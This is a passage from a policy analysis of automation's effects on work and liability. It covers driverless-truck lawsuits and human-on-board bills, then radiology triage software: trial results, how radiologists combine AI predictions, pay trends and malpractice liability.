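The union's cost estimate includes what developers would spend on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. Because that spending would create jobs, the court can use the estimate to judge the size of the rule's effects, but not to conclude that workers would lose overall. In its complaint, the union also warns that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 drivers in California. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports a figure of around 400,000. Viscelli's estimate for the whole country is 294,000. The 200,000 figure covers semi-truck drivers across the state, including local drivers whose work would be much harder to automate.

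Even so, the claim that a rule allowing driverless trucks will eliminate no jobs is hard to defend except in the very short term. The industry's trade association called the lawsuit a last-ditch attempt to undermine the regulator. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an op-ed from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, accuses the union of abandoning its history of adapting to new technology.

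The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet, and the state may reverse the heavy-truck rules before it does. Teamsters California (2026) said in its announcement of the suit that Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, had committed to reversing them. Becerra won the election in November (LAist, *Xavier Becerra is California’s next governor*, 2026). Reversing the rules would probably require new formal rulemaking, which would give developers time to continue testing.

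### Bills that would keep a person on board

The Teamsters have also asked legislatures to require a human in every autonomous truck. In 2026, Colorado's legislature passed a bill that would have required someone with a commercial licence to ride in the truck, monitor its driving and step in if necessary. The vote was 59 to 4 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*, 2026). Fines would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offence. The requirement would have ended in September 2031, after the state patrol had reported on its safety effects. Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on 28 May, arguing that it could keep the state from benefiting from safer technology.

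Polis and Gavin Newsom, the departing governor of California, have each vetoed two such bills. Jenkins reports that similar bills failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas in 2025. Another passed Alaska's House unanimously but stalled in its Senate in 2026.

These requirements would remove most of the reason to buy the technology. In the earlier cost example, a conventional truck costs $2.30 a mile. If the carrier pays 85 cents a mile for Aurora's software and keeps the driver, the cost rises to $3.15. The truck would also have to stop whenever the driver needed to rest, so it would lose the extra mileage that provided most of the saving. A rule like Colorado's would protect long-haul jobs mainly by discouraging carriers from using autonomous trucks. If carriers used them anyway, the driver's job would be to watch the machine, as the safety driver's was in Uber's Arizona crash.

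Congress may eventually set national rules. A House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill, on 22 May. Under the bill, developers would have to certify that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones, according to *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. Trucks carrying hazardous materials would still need a person on board.

The bill would also clarify that an existing federal power covers autonomous trucks. The Department of Transportation can override a state safety rule that is stricter than a federal one if the state rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate trade. It has rarely done so, but in 2018 it overrode California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers. A future administration could try to override a state rule that requires a human on board.

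The bill would fund training for drivers and mechanics affected by new technology. But it hadn't become law by early November, when *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) urged Congress to abandon it.

### Who pays when a driverless truck crashes

When a careless truck driver causes a crash, the driver's employer normally pays, because US law makes employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. The driver may also lose their licence or face criminal charges. When no one is driving, liability depends on who operates the truck and what went wrong.

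If the developer acts as the carrier, as in Aurora's full-service arrangement, one company writes the software, controls the truck and buys the insurance. An injured motorist has an obvious company to claim against, whether the cause was a software error or poor maintenance. The tractor's manufacturer could still be liable for a defect such as faulty brakes.

If a carrier buys the truck and subscribes to the software, as Hirschbach intends to do, responsibility is divided between the carrier and the software developer. Suppose a truck hits a stopped car because its sensors were dirty. The carrier may have failed to clean them, or the software may have failed to detect that they were no longer working well. The injured person can sue both companies, which may then blame each other, and the developer probably holds most of the data needed to settle the dispute. The companies' contract can determine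 which of them ends up paying, but it can't normally stop the victim from suing either one. A carrier buying 500 trucks is in a better position to negotiate that contract than one buying five.

The federal bill would clarify part of this. The manufacturer of a driverless truck would normally have to take on a human driver's duties in operating the truck in real time. Sidley concludes that the law would treat the manufacturer as the driver for liability purposes, but leave existing rules on strict liability and legal defences unchanged. Strict liability means that a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. It would matter which company counts as the manufacturer, because International builds Aurora's newest tractors, Roush installs the equipment and Aurora supplies the software.

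California already applies a similar idea to traffic offences. When an autonomous vehicle breaks the rules of the road, the police can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV within 72 hours.

Neither measure directly covers a mistake at the hub. If a worker there doesn't lock the coupling properly and the trailer comes loose on the highway, the worker's employer would normally be liable. The carrier might be as well, since federal rules make carriers responsible for the condition of their trucks. A long-haul driver has a strong personal reason to inspect the coupling well, because they will be driving the truck, and they may feel that something is wrong on the first bend. The hub worker stays behind, and their employer may judge them on how quickly trucks leave.

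When freight is damaged on an interstate trip, the shipper can generally claim from the carrier that accepted the load or the one that delivered it, wherever the damage happened. The carriers then have to work out who was at fault. If nobody recorded the trailer's condition at the hubs, the local driver who opens it at the warehouse may be blamed for damage that happened 400 miles earlier. Careful inspections protect that driver but slow each hand-off.

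California requires a special permit for remote drivers, who control the vehicle, but only an ordinary driver's licence for remote assistants, who advise it (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The federal bill would require both to hold a commercial licence and work in the US.

Suppose a truck stops at a confusing construction site, and a remote assistant looking at camera images approves a path around the cones. The truck then hits and kills a worker whom neither the assistant nor the software had detected. The developer employs the assistant and supplies the software, so it would probably pay damages whether the assistant or the software was at fault. It is less clear who would be criminally liable. After the Arizona crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber. The remote assistant could also be charged,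 despite having even less control over the vehicle than a safety driver.

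## Radiology triage: what the software reads and what happened to radiologists' work and pay

Radiologists have worked with image-reading software for much longer than truck drivers have with driverless trucks, so researchers can draw on randomised trials and years of pay figures. Triage software scores each scan for how likely it is to show disease. A hospital can use the score to reorder radiologists' reading queue, decide how many radiologists read each scan, or clear some scans with no human reader.

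### What hospitals do with the score

In the US, triage software mostly reorders the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate class for such products, which includes the chest X-ray tool CXRDetectAI, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. Another tool, BraveCX, looks for emergencies such as air or fluid around the lungs, according to Medical Device Network. If a patient with a collapsed lung is fortieth in the queue and each scan takes three minutes to read, moving that scan to the front shortens the patient's wait by about two hours, but the radiologist still reads all forty scans.

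Detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down by making them work out which of the software's findings are false, according to Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Europe's breast screening programmes, so the programmes can use the score to pick out scans that need only one reading, as in the Swedish trial. American programmes usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to drop.

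Clearing scans with no human reader is the rarest use of the software. The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* describes ChestLink, a chest X-ray tool from the company Oxipit that won European clearance in 2022. Clearance lets Oxipit sell the product but doesn't show how many hospitals use it. The best-known American equivalent is outside radiology. IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. It is only for adults with no earlier diagnosis, and it must refer patients to a specialist if the picture is poor.

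Routine checks on mostly healthy people are the obvious place to start using the software. Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act* gives the example of chest X-rays for Canadian visa applicants. If the government orders 25,000 a year and pays a radiologist about $10 to read each one, it spends about $250,000 a year, mostly to confirm that applicants are healthy.

### The Swedish trial in detail

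Gommers and colleagues enrolled women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. Only scans that received its top score still went to two radiologists. The table combines the journal's results with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

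| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive, so a good screening method should leave fewer of them. The rate was 12% lower with the software, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. But the difference was only 11 women, which chance could easily produce, and the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial's main aim was only to show that the software wouldn't raise the rate by 20% or more, and it narrowly met that aim.

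Most of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were probably slower-growing, because if they had all been about to surface within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by roughly 76 instead of 11. Finding slower-growing cancers early may make treatment easier, but some might never have caused harm. However, the share of cancers found at screening rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. The software group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 compared with 59), though these numbers are small.

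The 44% cut in workload comes from an interim analysis and is a reduction in readings, not hours. With two radiologists per woman, 100 women need 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves about 112, so roughly one woman in eight still had two readers.

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting the scans and how much from marking suspicious spots, because the software did both. It was also limited to one country, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Gommers says the results don't support replacing radiologists, since at least one radiologist read every scan.

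### Why seeing the software's answer may not help

In the Swedish trial, software and radiologists read the same images and did better together. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of pairing with 227 radiologists. Most came from teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, and the rest came from a Vietnamese hospital group.

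The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. They saw the X-ray alone, with the software's probability for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The software was trained only on X-rays and did not use the clinical history. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

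On its own, the software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Access to the clinical history cut radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the software lacked. A perfect combination of radiologist and software would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

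The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions helped radiologists when the software gave a disease a very low probability, and hurt their performance when it gave an intermediate one. Radiologists who were unsure did better with the predictions, while those who were already confident that the patient was healthy did worse.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the software's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. That alone would have made the software less helpful but never harmful, because they would still have adjusted their judgments in the right direction. The harm arose because they also treated the software as an independent second opinion when it had looked at the same image.

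For example, a radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The software puts it at 40%, and 20% of similar patients have the disease. A radiologist who treats the software's estimate as separate evidence will take it as a sign of disease, because it is double the usual rate. Giving that evidence full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to 73%. With the quarter weight that radiologists actually gave the software, the estimate rises to about 56%. But if the software's 40% comes from the same hazy patch, it adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

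The average also hides differences between radiologists. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists over 15 findings and found they were 90.1% accurate without the software and 90.6% accurate with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and among equally accurate ones, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. These are correlations, so they don't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help, but they make it worth trying. Moehring also suggested to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train software to focus on what the radiologist isn't already looking at.

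### Giving each scan to one reader

If radiologists don't combine the software's predictions well with their own judgment, a hospital may do better by dividing the scans between the software and the radiologists. When the software was confident that a disease was absent, radiologists did better if they saw its prediction, but the software alone did better still. When it was unsure, radiologists did best without seeing its prediction. Seeing the prediction also slowed them by about 4%.

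Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between software and radiologists for one finding, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the software's costs nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the software should handle almost every case. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should handle about half the cases, most of those without seeing the software's prediction. At the split that makes the fewest costly errors, the hospital also saves $4.90 a scan.

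The calculation considers only one disease at a time. A scan that the software rates as very unlikely to show a cloudy area could still show a broken rib. A hospital could take the radiologist off a scan only if the software were reliable on everything the scan might show.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a simpler way to find the best division of cases between software and people. It requires measuring only how often people are right at each level of confidence the software shows them. If the software is 95% sure and people who see this are right 88% of the time, the software should decide alone. If it is 60% sure and people are right 75% of the time, the case should go to a person.

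One experiment tested this on fact-checking, with volunteers judging whether statements were true. The best arrangement automated the cases where the software was confident and sent the rest to people. Showing people the software's predictions on their cases added almost no benefit. In a second experiment, the method predicted the accuracy of five different arrangements to within 1.6 percentage points.

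The researchers also estimated the effect of replacing the 2024 model in the experiment with a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best division still gave people some statements to check, but far fewer than before, and it was barely more accurate than full automation. Radiologists have training and patient records that volunteers checking facts don't, so their share of the work should shrink more slowly. Even so, a division that suits today's software may need to change with each new release.

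The Swedish and chest X-ray results don't necessarily conflict. The Swedish software changed how many people looked at each scan, so the riskiest scans got more attention. In the chest experiment, the radiologist read every scan, with or without a number beside it. The Swedish radiologists were also caring for real patients. A study of 27 breast radiologists, cited by Works in Progress, found essentially no link between their accuracy on a test set and on live patients, so experiments on old scans are a weak guide to what happens in a clinic. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) is closer to practice because it covers radiologists using software to look for clots in the lungs of real patients. They neither accepted all of its answers nor rejected them all, and they continued to differ in how often they agreed with it.

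### The scans that are left

The scans left for radiologists are harder on average, whichever ones the software takes. For example, if a radiologist has 70 easy scans that take two minutes each and 30 hard ones that take eight minutes each, and the software clears 60 of the easy ones, 10 easy and 30 hard scans remain.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read | 100 | 40 |
| Total reading time | 380 minutes | 260 minutes |
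| Average time per scan | 3.8 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Earnings at $10 a scan | $1,000 | $400 |
| Earnings per hour | $158 | $92 |

The software has removed 60% of the scans but only 32% of the work. Salaried radiologists now have a more demanding day. Those paid a fixed fee per scan, as many remote readers are, also earn over 40% less per hour unless the fee rises to about $17. Delve therefore proposes that health systems pay more for scans on which the software is uncertain, much as they pay surgeons more for difficult operations.

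The Swedish arrangement has a different effect because people still read the easy scans. If the software gave its top score to 87% of the cancers, as it did on past screening data, about one in 20 of the scans read by two radiologists would show cancer, compared with about one in 1,000 of those read by one. A radiologist could read low-risk scans for days without finding a cancer and, like the safety driver in Uber's test car, would have to stay alert for something that almost never happens.

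### Relying on the software too much

Automation bias means giving a machine's answer more weight than it deserves. In the chest experiment, radiologists on average gave the software's answers too little weight, but older studies of breast screening found that radiologists relied on the software when it was wrong.

The FDA approved the first computer aids for mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra per scan for using them. By 2010 clinicians used them on about 74% of US mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

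One reason may be that radiologists relaxed when the software marked nothing. In a 2004 experiment, 20 breast screening specialists who read with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed. Part of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups, but a 2011 review also found that clinicians given wrong guidance by a system were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than colleagues working without it.

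Automation bias matters more if a hospital drops the second reader, since nobody else may notice what the first one misses. In the Swedish trial, any automation bias was too small to outweigh the software's help. But most of those radiologists had years of experience. The trial also measured their work only with the software on, so it can't show how well they would read without it after a few years of using it.

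The best-known evidence on whether doctors lose skill after working with such software comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths, looking only at procedures done without it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

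This fits deskilling, but the study wasn't randomised, and the centres became much busier. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, including those done with software, so tired or hurried doctors could explain some of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to the software pointing things out and looked less carefully when it was off. The result is the same for patients, but a lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

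Radiologists in training have a different problem because they are learning with the software from the start. If it clears most normal scans, they will see fewer of the ordinary cases that teach them what normal looks like.

### Pay, posts and scan volumes

Radiologists' pay has risen along with the use of AI. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a survey that puts average US pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Works in Progress gives a slightly earlier figure of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so real pay grew by only about a tenth before the latest rise.

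Employers are short of radiologists. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 job postings in May 2026, and a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, while the number of working radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to the CNN story *This job has become the ultimate case study* (GRASP Lab, 2026).

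### Did AI raise radiologists' pay?

Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the growth in the number of radiologists to AI, which it says makes them more effective and therefore more in demand. For this to be true, the software would have to make reading scans faster or cheaper, and doctors would have to respond by ordering so many more scans that radiologists ended up busier than before.

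Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. The typical wait for an X-ray report on a discharged emergency patient fell from 76 hours to 38 as departments went digital. Shorter waits greatly increased demand for scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

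Reading with AI hasn't yet produced a similar jump in speed. Only around 30% of US radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist who runs a large practice in Michigan, told the publication that the software adds work and mental load. Langlotz's comment and the 4% slowdown in the chest experiment also suggest that AI hasn't made reading much faster. Some newer tools may do better. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its software saves radiologists close to an hour a shift by writing the conclusions of their reports, though he is describing his own product.

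AI may have done more at the scanning stage. René Vidal of the University of Pennsylvania says in the GRASP Lab story that AI helps machines capture good MRI images from fewer measurements, so a hospital can see more patients in the same time. Scans become cheaper to produce but not much faster to read, so reading becomes the bottleneck and the people who do it become more valuable. AI could plausibly raise radiologists' pay this way, but this effect is separate from triage.

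Most of the rise in pay has other likely explanations. Ageing, the one people cite most often, explains little of the recent growth in scans on its own. Older people have at least twice as many scans per person as others, and the share of Americans aged 65 or over rose from about 16% in 2018 to about 18% in 2025. If they have exactly twice as many, that shift adds less than 2% to the total. Population growth adds about another 4%. Together they account for roughly a quarter of the 25% rise in scans, or somewhat more if the oldest patients have far more than twice as many scans as others.

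The rest must come from doctors ordering more scans for similar patients. Eric Christensen, who directs research at a radiology policy institute, told Issue Number One that emergency doctors without time for a full examination find it easier to order a scan. Fear of lawsuits also leads them to order more scans.

More demand raises pay only if the number of radiologists can't keep up, and training takes five or six years. Doctors who filled the record number of training places in 2025 won't qualify until about 2030. Medicare's rule that a physician must do the final read also means each extra scan needs a radiologist, even where software could read it. But payment rules also push pay down. Chang says the fee per scan keeps falling, so radiologists can earn more only by reading more scans or by persuading hospitals to top up their income.

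Remote reading has opposite effects on radiologists' bargaining power. A radiologist who can work for a hospital anywhere in the country can more credibly threaten to leave, which helps explain why hospitals have to pay so much. But hospitals can also buy readings from a wider pool of people. The companies that supplied most of the radiologists in the chest experiment hire in the US and abroad, and charged the researchers $7.50 to $13 a case.

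Scarcity alone is enough to explain the pay rise. A better test of triage software's effect would compare radiologists' pay with that of other specialists who also have long training and ageing patients but use little AI. Until someone does that, the pay figures show that a decade of AI hasn't hurt radiologists as a group, but not that it helped.

### When the software pays for itself

A hospital that adds triage software without reducing how much radiologists read may never recover the cost. If a reading costs $10 and the software costs $2 a scan, the total is $12. To break even, the software has to save a fifth of the radiologist's time or remove one scan in five from the list. The chest experiment found no time saving. In a European screening programme, two readings would cost $20 at the same prices, while the Swedish arrangement would cost about $13, including the software.

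Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospital system, said in 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an AuntMinnie article by an executive at Rad AI, quotes him and objects that radiologists do more than analyse images. Both sides have a financial interest, since Katz runs hospitals and Rad AI sells software to help radiologists.

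The break-even calculation leaves out the value of finding disease earlier. Prashant Warier, who founded the imaging company Qure.ai, told Issue Number One that the company sells early diagnosis more than reduced workload. Software that catches a cancer a year sooner may be worth the price even though it lengthens the radiologist's day. The evidence for such benefits is thin, however. AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* describes a review, presented by the health economist Lucy Gregory, of 31 economic evaluations. Nearly all the evaluations found the tool they assessed cost-effective, but fewer than half had counted the cost of adopting it.

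If software replaced some reading, how much radiologists lost would depend on the rest of their job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also taught, supervised scans and advised other doctors. These tasks are hard to separate from reading, which makes the job a strong bundle. A remote radiologist paid per scan does almost nothing but read. That job is a weak bundle, and the hospital that buys the readings can switch some of them to software without reorganising anything.

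Langlotz and colleagues project that AI could cut radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, but they expect growth in scans to more than make up for it, Ridley reports in *Week in Review*. To restore the lost hours, the number of scans would have to rise by about 49% in five years. At the pace of 2018 to 2025, it would rise by about 17%, and even the boom after hospitals went digital works out to about 34% per insured patient. Unless AI raises demand faster than digital images did, total hours would fall. The current shortage of radiologists would absorb some of that fall before anyone lost a job.

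In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review, to two systems that draft whole chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). These systems could bring the time savings closer. They would divide the job by stage, as with the lawyer's brief, and the time saved would depend on how long radiologists take to check the drafts.

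Radiologists' bargaining power is therefore strongest now, while hospitals can't fill radiology posts. AuntMinnieEurope's *Who will get rich out of radiology AI?* summarises an article in which the radiologist Christoph Agten and a co-author warn that automation has tended to reduce labour's share of income. They advise colleagues to buy a stake in a practice or move towards procedures that are harder to automate.

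## Radiology triage: who is liable for a missed finding

A physician has to sign each reading, which helps keep radiologists scarce and well paid but also makes them the obvious people to sue. Suppose a woman gets a clear result from her screening mammogram. Eighteen months later a doctor diagnoses breast cancer, goes back to the old image and sees a small tumour on it. Her claim depends on what the software did with that image and whether a radiologist looked at it.

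To win a malpractice claim over a missed cancer, a patient has to show that her care fell below what a reasonably careful professional would have provided, and that this caused her injury. If the tumour was growing slowly, finding it earlier might have changed little.

An American patient can sue the radiologist for negligence, the hospital for the mistakes of people acting on its behalf, and the developer for a defective product (*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care*, 2026). She can sue several of them at once. The defendants in a Georgia case over a misread CT scan include a hospital system and a remote-reading company (Stempniak, *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care*, 2026).

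EU countries apply their own negligence law to doctors and hospitals but share common rules on defective products. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) updates those rules and expressly counts software as a product. Liability is strict, so the patient only has to prove that the software was defective and harmed her. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older software stays under a 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counts as a product, unless a later update substantially changes the software.

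### The radiologist dismissed a correct warning

If the software marked the tumour but the radiologist decided it was normal tissue, the radiologist is the main defendant in both the US and the EU, because the software detected the tumour. A hospital that employs the radiologist may also have to pay. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* notes that doctors in Europe have no settled professional standard for using AI, so a court would ask whether the radiologist took due care.

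The developer could still face a claim if the warning was easy to overlook. Under the EU directive, a product's foreseeable use includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. A patient could argue that software is defective if it surrounds each real finding with dozens of false ones, even when it marks the right spot.

### The radiologist and the software both missed it

If the software gave the scan a low score and the radiologist also missed the tumour, the case against the radiologist depends on whether a careful colleague would have spotted it. If the low score also meant that one radiologist read the scan instead of two, the patient could blame the screening programme for dropping the second reader. The programme could answer that radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers that way.

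American patients may struggle to hold an AI developer liable. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, but radiology has few precedents.

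In the EU, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume there is one. A product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, can also be defective because it failed to do so. But no software finds every cancer, so one miss won't normally prove a defect. The patient would need evidence that the software performed worse than the public was entitled to expect.

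The developer could also argue that the radiologist's decision, not the software, caused the harm. The directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability because someone else contributed to the damage. But van Staalduinen (2024), in *European Product Liability for AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, concluded from the draft directive that this rule doesn't apply to software that only advises a clinician.

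There is also an argument about whether bad advice can make a product defective. The EU's top court ruled in 2021 that a newspaper wasn't defective even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Van Staalduinen argues that diagnostic software is different because it produces the advice, while the newspaper only printed it.

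A patient whose cancer was visible on the scan may get no compensation if the radiologist was careful and the software was as good as anyone could expect. The same can happen when only people read the scan, but software adds another defendant with a plausible defence.

### Nobody read the scan

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won the first European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist still reads every scan that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal.

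With no radiologist to sue, the patient would turn to the developer and the screening programme. The developer couldn't blame a radiologist's judgment. The programme might be negligent if it used the software on scans outside the certified use or ignored signs that the software's performance was falling. A hospital that substantially modifies the software, perhaps by retraining it on its own scans, can become liable as a manufacturer, a risk Ampovska examines in *From user to manufacturer*.

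Records would matter a great deal in such a case. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that Vara monitors its software's performance at each site. Under the new directive, a court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. Even with the records, the patient could lose, because a court might not call the software defective for missing her cancer if it misses fewer cancers than radiologists do.

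The nearest American precedent is IDx-DR, eye-screening software that works without a doctor. According to Works in Progress, its maker, Digital Diagnostics, promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by a wrong result if they followed the FDA label.

### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice cases end in settlements outside the public record, so researchers have used invented cases to test how juries react. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published the best-known experiment in NEJM AI in June 2025. It had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied whether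 AI software had agreed with the radiologist or flagged the abnormality.

Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that when the software had flagged the problem the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the software had also missed it. Bernstein warned that missing something the software caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without software.

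Telling participants how often the software was wrong reduced the share who ruled against the radiologist, as it should. If the software flags 100 scans and five of them show cancer, a good radiologist will correctly dismiss most of the flags, but a jury hears only about one that turned out to be real. Without the error rate, jurors can't tell that 95 of the 100 flags were false.

A 2026 follow-up in Nature Health, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, used the brain bleed case with 282 participants. When the software flagged the scan and the radiologist then read it once and saw no bleed, nearly 75% of participants decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The share was 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the software's result and missed the bleed both times.

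That is awkward for triage software, which moves suspicious scans to the top of the list. The radiologist knows a scan was flagged before looking at it, so they can't give an independent first reading. Rereading flagged scans also takes time. If the software flags ten of 100 scans and each reading takes four minutes, the second readings add 40 minutes to a 400-minute day. It is also unknown whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the software misses the problem too, according to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal.

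Participants judged a short written case, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and have to agree on a verdict, so the percentages are not the odds of losing in court. The differences between versions of the case are better evidence than the percentages themselves.

Juries don't decide malpractice cases everywhere. In Germany, the opinions of court-appointed medical experts usually carry the most weight. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a case about chemotherapy doses.

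When the software recommended the standard dose, US adults rated accepting its advice at 5.45 and rejecting it at 4.74. German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31, almost the same gap. When the software recommended an unusual dose, all three groups rated the two choices similarly. Doctors may therefore be safe in refusing unusual advice, at least about drugs. It is unclear how this applies to radiology, because a warning about a spot on a scan is neither standard nor unusual treatment.

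### Pressure to agree with the software

The experiments suggest that a radiologist who overrules the software takes a personal legal risk. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

Suppose a radiologist judges that a flagged spot has a one in 1,000 chance of being cancer. If a follow-up scan costs $300, checking 1,000 such spots costs $300,000 and finds one cancer. Patients and insurers pay for the scans, and 999 healthy people wait anxiously for results. The radiologist pays nothing and avoids a lawsuit, so ordering the scan is the safe choice for the radiologist even when it isn't worth the money.

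There is little direct evidence that radiologists already behave this way because of AI. The experiments measured how jurors assign blame rather than what doctors do. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. Several described taking precautions to limit legal risk, such as consulting other specialists before prescribing, and one worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting the software's advice might affect their liability. But all ten worried that relying too heavily on the software could be negligent.

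More deference to the software wouldn't always hurt patients. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave its output too little weight, so some pressure to defer might improve their accuracy. But wrong output can also mislead them, as Bernstein told AJMC (2026). Legal pressure applies whether the software is right or wrong, because radiologists have to decide before anyone knows which it is.

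### Why a physician still signs

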